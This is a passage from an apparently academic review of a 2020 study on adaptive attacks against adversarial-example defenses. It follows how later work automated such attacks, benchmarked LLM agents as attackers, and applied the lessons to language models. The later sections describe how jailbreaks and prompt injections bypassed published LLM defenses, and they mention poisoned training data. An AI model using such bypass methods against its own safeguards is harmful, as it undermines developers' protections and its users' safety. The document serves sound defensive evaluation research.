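Yao and colleagues also compared their tool with three hand-made attacks, two of them from the 2020 study. The third was an attack on a detector by Stutz and colleagues, which its own designers had written:

| Defense | Accuracy under hand-made attack | Accuracy under Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 0.16% | 2.31% |
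| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 0% | 3.07% |
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 31.6% | 39.5% with three attacks, 26.9% with eight |

For k-Winners Take All, the researchers first removed NES from the search because they regarded it as the method Tramèr and colleagues had used. The tool found a sequence of three Square Attacks instead. Their understanding of the 2020 attack supports the view that it compared losses at nearby points and did not average true gradients.

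The tool's best attack against *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* was PGD with a loss that only lowers the correct class's score. Yao and colleagues explain that this fairly weak attack works because it doesn't make the network overconfident, so the detector accepts the image. None of the tool's attacks took the detector into account while making an example. The tool kept the attacks whose examples got past it. Tramèr and colleagues had reached the same kind of image by reasoning about what the detector measures.

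Yao and colleagues concede that truly new attacks require creativity that fully automated methods lack, that their set of parts will always be incomplete, and that experts will still have to design new types of attack. These concessions give the 2020 study only limited support, because Tramèr and colleagues insist that their thirteen breaks needed no new techniques. If so, the hard part was choosing and combining known techniques, which is what a search program does.

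The obstacle in practice is that a program can only combine the parts it has. By a rough count, about eight of the thirteen hand-made attacks use only parts that Adaptive AutoAttack contains. The other five need something else:

- a limit on the number of changed pixels, for the sparse Fourier defense
- a target phrase whose beginning must match the first part of a recording, for the speech detector
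- a match to VGG features, for the generative classifier
- a loss that switches goals once the target class is ahead, for the asymmetrical defense
- a search along the line between two images, for Turning a Weakness into a Strength

The missing line search did little harm on CIFAR-10, since the tool broke the defense another way. Somebody could also add all five parts. But Yao and colleagues chose the tool's parts by studying earlier breaks, including the 2020 ones, so the tool partly automates what people had already worked out by hand.

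### How many of the thirteen needed a tailored attack?

The reviewer of the 2020 study who asked this reasoned that AutoAttack should also break any defense that had fallen to better PGD settings.

The answer depends on what counts as a break. The 2020 study needed only an attack that did clearly better than the original ones. By that standard, none of the four shared defenses needed a tailored attack. Turning a Weakness into a Strength probably didn't either, at least on CIFAR-10, where AutoAttack left 6.25% accuracy in the tests by Yao and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues say that AutoAttack can't be applied directly to detectors, but Yao and colleagues needed only to check each finished example against the detector. (The designers of this one had warned against using it on CIFAR-10, so the result says less about ImageNet.)

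For the other eight, the best guide is how the successful attack worked. EMPIR fell to plain PGD on the average of its networks, and Mixup Inference fell to averaged gradients, so AutoAttack would probably have exposed both. Error Correcting Codes is harder to judge, because its damaged gradient would hinder three of AutoAttack's four components but not Square Attack. The sparse Fourier defense needed an attack for a different distance measure, and the speech defense needed one for a different kind of data, but neither attack necessarily required a clever idea.

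That leaves The Odds are Odd, the generative classifier and Asymmetrical Adversarial Training. In the original tests, the first two defenses' detectors caught more than 97% of standard PGD examples. To beat the third, an attacker has to raise the right detector's score, which AutoAttack cannot do. Between three and six of the thirteen defenses probably needed a tailored attack to show that their claims were too high. More of them needed one to reduce accuracy to zero.

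Automation can therefore be useful even if it is incomplete. A standard tool makes it harder for designers to neglect strong attacks, which one reviewer feared they might do. AutoAttack appeared too late for the designers of these defenses to use, but it would have revealed weaknesses in several of the defenses before publication.

### Language models as attackers

Language-model agents can read a paper and write new code, which AutoAttack and Adaptive AutoAttack can't do, so they are a more direct test of whether a machine can do the researcher's job. Carlini and Tramèr, two of the 2020 study's four authors, later helped build a benchmark for such agents. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives agents the code of published defenses and requires them to produce adversarial versions of 1,000 images for each defense.

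The benchmark has 75 implementations. Twenty-four come from a self-study course and are defenses from the literature, rewritten to be easy to analyse. The other 51 are real research code. To find them, the team started with 612,495 papers, narrowed these to 211 suitable defenses with public code, and got the code running for 46. Some papers yielded more than one implementation.

An attack succeeds if it reduces a defense's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images. The team built an agent that works in four stages, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it got this far on the 51 real implementations:

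| Stage | Implementations completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the whole calculation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out an attack with one gradient step | 13 |
| Carry out an attack with many steps | 11 |

Many of the failures had little to do with adversarial examples. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. But when a defense's gradient pointed in a useless direction, the agents never found the right repair. Making such repairs was a large part of what Tramèr and colleagues did by hand. Giving the agents a published attack on the same defense didn't significantly improve their success rate.

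The figures differ between the preprint and the version that the team published at ICML 2025, where Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added newer models:

| Version | Attacker | Exercise-style defenses broken | Real implementations broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Preprint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| ICML | Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| ICML | Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

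The score was 37%, but even a perfect attacker might not have broken all of the other 63%, because the benchmark includes some adversarially trained models that may really keep more than half of their accuracy. The threshold would also count some of the 2020 study's own breaks as failures. For example, the study's attack on Mixup Inference reduced accuracy from 84.2% on clean images to 43.9%, which is still more than half. But the team warns that a success isn't a definitive break of the published defense, because some implementations are simplified or have poor settings.

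By 2025, agents could carry out the whole process on a minority of real defenses, from running the code to producing adversarial images. In the preprint's tests, they mostly automated the programming and the standard attack but still failed at the diagnosis that makes an attack adaptive. The best success rate for a single model rose from 21% to 30% between the preprint's two versions, and all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

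## How have later researchers used and cited the study?

### A ranking with room for adaptive attacks

In *RobustBench* (2021), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues described a public ranking of the same name, whose rules draw partly on the 2020 study. The team normally runs AutoAttack, an automated attack, on each submitted model instead of relying on the designers' figures. Citing Tramèr and colleagues, it also invites outside researchers to try adaptive attacks, partly to stop designers from fitting new defenses to AutoAttack. A separate column shows each model's lowest accuracy under any attack so far.

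Inviting researchers to submit evaluations would probably not have been enough on its own. An earlier project, RobustML, relied entirely on such submissions, and Croce and colleagues write that it received too few to give a full picture of the field. Adaptive attacks take up experts' time, and researchers have no obligation to test other people's defenses.

AutoAttack is dependable only on some kinds of model, so the ranking has three entry rules. The right-hand column is a rough sorting of the study's thirteen defenses, not RobustBench's own:

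| Rule | Defenses it would exclude |
|---|---|
| The gradient must not generally be zero | EMPIR |
| The same input must always give the same output | ME-Net, Mixup Inference, The Odds are Odd, Turning a Weakness into a Strength, Generative Classifiers |
| Classifying an image must not involve an optimisation loop | Robust Sparse Fourier Transform |

The speech defense would also be ineligible because the ranking covers only images, as would Asymmetrical Adversarial Training because it rejects some inputs instead of classifying them. That leaves four of the thirteen eligible. The ranking's figures are therefore reliable largely because it excludes the kinds of defense that most need an adaptive attack. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these exclusions may bias the ranking and say they will relax the rules if a reliable standard test for the excluded defenses appears.

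They also added a warning to AutoAttack for models that meet the rules but whose robustness it may overestimate. The warning appears when Square Attack, the black-box component, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved, which is a sign of gradient masking. In 2021 only one entry triggered the warning, a model by Xiao and colleagues whose figures match those for k-Winners Take All. AutoAttack had left it with 18.5% accuracy, and 30 random restarts of Square Attack reduced this to 7.4%, well above the 0.16% left by the hand-made attack.

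The best entries in 2021 were all variants of adversarial training, with additions such as extra training data.

### Nine defenses that optimise while they classify

The third rule excludes defenses that adjust the image or the network for every input, for example by searching for a version of the image without the perturbation. In 2022, two years after the study, a team that included Croce and Hein, the designers of AutoAttack, attacked nine of these defenses individually. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, use "adaptive" for the defense as well as the attack. These are their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except for the defense by Chen and colleagues, where the bound was 2/255:

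| Designers of the defense | Reported accuracy | After the new attack | Underlying model alone | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Chen and colleagues | 50% | 5.6% | 0% | 59× |
| Wu and colleagues | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Shi and colleagues | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 518× |
| Qian and colleagues | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
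| Hwang and colleagues | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Yoon and colleagues | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% | 176× |

All nine claimed accuracies were too high, but five of the defenses still had more than 40% accuracy under attack. That accuracy came from the robust models they were built on, as it had with Mixup Inference. Four of the five defenses made their model slightly worse, and the other made no difference. The defense by Yoon and colleagues is the most interesting exception, because its underlying model had no robustness. Some of its 33.7% accuracy may be real protection, but the attack ran for only ten steps, and a longer one might lower the figure.

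The defense by Alfarra and colleagues shows how a defense can stop an attack without making the network more robust. It changes each image to make the network more confident in the answer it already gives. This hardly ever changes the answer, but it flattens the loss, which hinders attacks that use gradients or scores. Under an attack that used only the final labels, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defense.

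Some designers had gotten misleading results from AutoAttack because they ran it on the underlying model and then tested the resulting images on the full defense. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. If the underlying model resists attack on 54% of the images, at least 54% of the test set comes back unchanged, and correct answers on those clean images are counted as robustness. The defense by Kang and colleagues had 60.9% accuracy in this kind of test, but 52.2% when the test kept the perturbations that had failed to fool the underlying model.

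In 2022, Croce, Gowal and colleagues found that the best attack differed from one defense to the next, although its main parts came from earlier work. Tramèr and colleagues had said the same about the thirteen defenses they studied. The 2022 paper adds six recommendations to the 2019 testing guidelines, and the last is to always try an attack designed for the particular defense. Such an attack should do better than a non-adaptive one, but those in the original papers by Mao and colleagues and by Hwang and colleagues did not.

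### Testing the attack instead of the defense

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack is too weak. Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini, three of the 2020 study's four authors, later helped develop a way to tell these apart. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, plant adversarial examples in a defense and check whether the attack finds them:

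1. Take a clean image and make randomly altered copies of it, some well inside the perturbation bound and some exactly on its edge.
2. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last. Train a new last layer that separates the two groups of copies without a single error.
3. Run the original evaluation's attack on this new two-class model, starting from the clean image.

The new model gives every copy on the edge a different label from the clean image, so each of those copies is an adversarial example, and any competent attack should find one. Zimmermann and colleagues count an attack as failing the test if it succeeds on fewer than 95% of the images. They also try random perturbations, because if guessing can pass the test, passing it is little evidence that an attack is good.

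For detectors, they run the test twice, first planting examples that the detector accepts and then examples that it rejects. To pass the second version, the attack has to find an example that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck but should not pass both.

"Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations" (2022) introduced a test that plants adversarial examples in a model and checks whether an attack finds them. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defenses failed the test. About half of these thirteen defenses were also in the 2020 study. Earlier attacks had already broken eleven of the thirteen, and the test led to new breaks of the other two. In the evaluation of one of these two, the attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time because part of the network kept changing during the attack. Fixing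 this and running more PGD steps reduced the defense's accuracy from 60% to 1% or less. The evaluation of the other defense left out the detector it was supposed to test, and a feature-matching attack reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Sen and colleagues, who designed EMPIR, ran one of the two evaluations that wrongly passed the test. Their attack pushed each image away from the label the model predicted, not from the correct label. If the model already mistook a cat for a dog, the attack could correct the mistake and raise the measured accuracy. The test can't detect this fault because its two-class model never misclassifies a clean image. The fault may also help explain why even the undefended network in the EMPIR paper seemed to keep about 11% accuracy under a very large perturbation.

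The 2020 study's own attack on Mixup Inference also failed the test. Tramèr and colleagues had expected that more steps would improve the attack.

Zimmermann and colleagues claim only that a sound attack must pass the test; passing it doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough. The test also needs redesigning for defenses with an unusual final step, and may be impossible to adapt for some generative classifiers. Still, it gives designers a concrete check they can run before publishing, which the 2020 study's list of themes did not provide.

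### From images to language models

Much of the recent work that cites the study concerns language models. Researchers have proposed many defenses against two kinds of attack on these models, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developers tried to prevent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, to make it act against its user's wishes.

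*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2020 study as evidence that adaptive attacks are a standard way to test defenses. The researchers got past all eight defenses they tested, with a success rate above 50% against each. Their experiments used two small models and 100 test cases, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger systems.

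Carlini and Tramèr also co-wrote a larger study, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which bypassed twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of them with a success rate above 90%. Most of the papers proposing these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues cite the 2020 study as part of a long pattern in which variants of simple, known attacks break defenses published at leading conferences. Like Tramèr and colleagues, they say that existing attack ideas were enough to break the defenses they tested.

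Their more original argument is that testing got worse when the field moved from images to language models. Many designers now test a defense on a fixed list of prompts that worked against earlier models. Others run a general-purpose attack from an earlier paper without adapting it to the defense. A defense can do well on both tests by blocking familiar prompts and still fail against an attacker who writes new ones.

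Nasr and colleagues trace this to the field's success with images. Programs such as PGD needed little computation and found adversarial images far better than any person could, so researchers expected similar programs to work on text. But text attacks can't make tiny, smooth changes, since swapping one word may change a model's response unpredictably. They also take a lot of computation. One widely used method makes 256,000 queries to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Skilled people often do better by trial and error. Nasr and colleagues included a competition with more than 500 human attackers in their study.

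In the 2020 study, people worked out how to attack each defense, and a program then searched for the adversarial examples. Attacks on language models may require people to do much of the searching as well, which would make a thorough test harder for designers to run.

The explanation is convincing, but Nasr and colleagues go too far when they claim that adaptive testing of language-model defenses is "strictly *worse*" than adaptive testing was in adversarial machine learning a decade ago. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no defense papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, which left little room for testing to get worse. The comparison works better with 2020, when at least eight of the thirteen papers had one. Nasr and colleagues also give examples of current practice, citing eight papers for the fixed lists and three for the unadapted attacks, but these show only that the habits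 exist, not how common they are.

### What happens to the findings in citation

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) show that altered images can fool commercial AI systems that answer questions about pictures. In an appendix, they write that the thirteen defenses "could be broken using similar adaptive strategies". The 2020 study reports nearly the opposite, that no single strategy would have been enough for all of them.

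Tramèr co-authored the 2026 paper, so ignorance of the study can't explain the sentence. It follows a description of the breaks of 2017 and 2018, and "similar" may mean similar to those earlier attacks rather than to each other. That reading is more accurate, since the thirteen breaks used existing techniques. But a reader who hasn't seen the study could easily conclude that one attack method works on every defense, which is what Tramèr and colleagues most wanted to prevent.

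The same appendix says that Athalye and colleagues circumvented all seven defenses that masked gradients, but they circumvented six completely and one only partially.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026), a paper on systems that look up documents before answering, describes the study as repeating the 2018 exercise on thirteen more defenses "with the same outcome". But two of the nine defenses tested in 2018 held up, and masked gradients don't explain all the failures of 2020. *TriShieldRAG* also says the study's lesson is to test against an attacker who knows how the defense works. That was already the lesson of 2017, and the paper omits the newer point that such a test can still be too weak. It does include the important detail that the earlier defenses took custom attacks to break.

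Croce and colleagues say in the RobustBench paper that "many" of the recent defenses with adaptive evaluations could still be broken, which the study supports. Zimmermann and colleagues make a stronger claim, that later attacks break most published defenses, and cite the study among several works as support. Thirteen hand-picked defenses can't show that by themselves, although Croce and Hein's tests of 49 models make it more plausible.

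Even the word "broken" can mislead, because it suggests that nothing was left. In fact, some of the thirteen models still resisted many attacks.

The successor study, by Nasr and colleagues, has also been overstated in a later paper. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which proposes new ways to detect prompt injections, says they reported success rates above 90% against twelve defenses, but their abstract claims this only for most of the twelve.

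### Do designers follow the advice?

There is more evidence that researchers cite the advice than that they follow it. At least four of the nine test-time defenses from 2020 to 2022 were published with an attack designed for the defense, but all nine robustness claims were still too high. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) study defenses for AI agents that use websites. They write that designers typically test against fixed attacks. Their own adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. Of three recent defenses whose testing they describe, one was trained against adaptive text attacks, one was tested against a single fixed instruction aimed at its guard, and one was not tested against any tailored attack.

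Some designers do test their own defenses against adaptive attacks. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) proposes a defense against malicious instructions and reports that it stopped 94% of a fixed set of attacks, but only 87% when the attackers were built specifically to beat it. The same people built the defense and the attackers, so the modest drop could mean either that the defense is strong or that the attackers are weak. A test with planted weaknesses, like the one by Zimmermann and colleagues, would help to show which.

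*TraceGuard* (2026) illustrates another difficulty, which is that a failed adaptive attack can be hard to interpret. The defense filters out poisoned training data, meaning examples that an attacker has planted to make a model misbehave later. Its designers altered the poisoned images to make them harder for the filter to detect, but the attacks then succeeded less than 10% of the time even without the filter. Poison may have to be detectable to work, which would favor the defense, or the designers may have adapted the attack badly. Yu and colleagues faced the same question when their attack seemed unable to pass both of their detector's tests, and a better search later found images that passed both.

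A clearer case comes from work on model inversion, in which someone with access to a model tries to reconstruct its training data, such as people's faces. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), designers of defenses against model inversion still make limited use of adaptive attacks. Struppek and colleagues did use them in 2024, varying the attack's loss, learning rate and starting points, but they did not combine a cross-entropy loss with a higher learning rate. A later attack that included both changes showed the defense to be more vulnerable than their tests had suggested.
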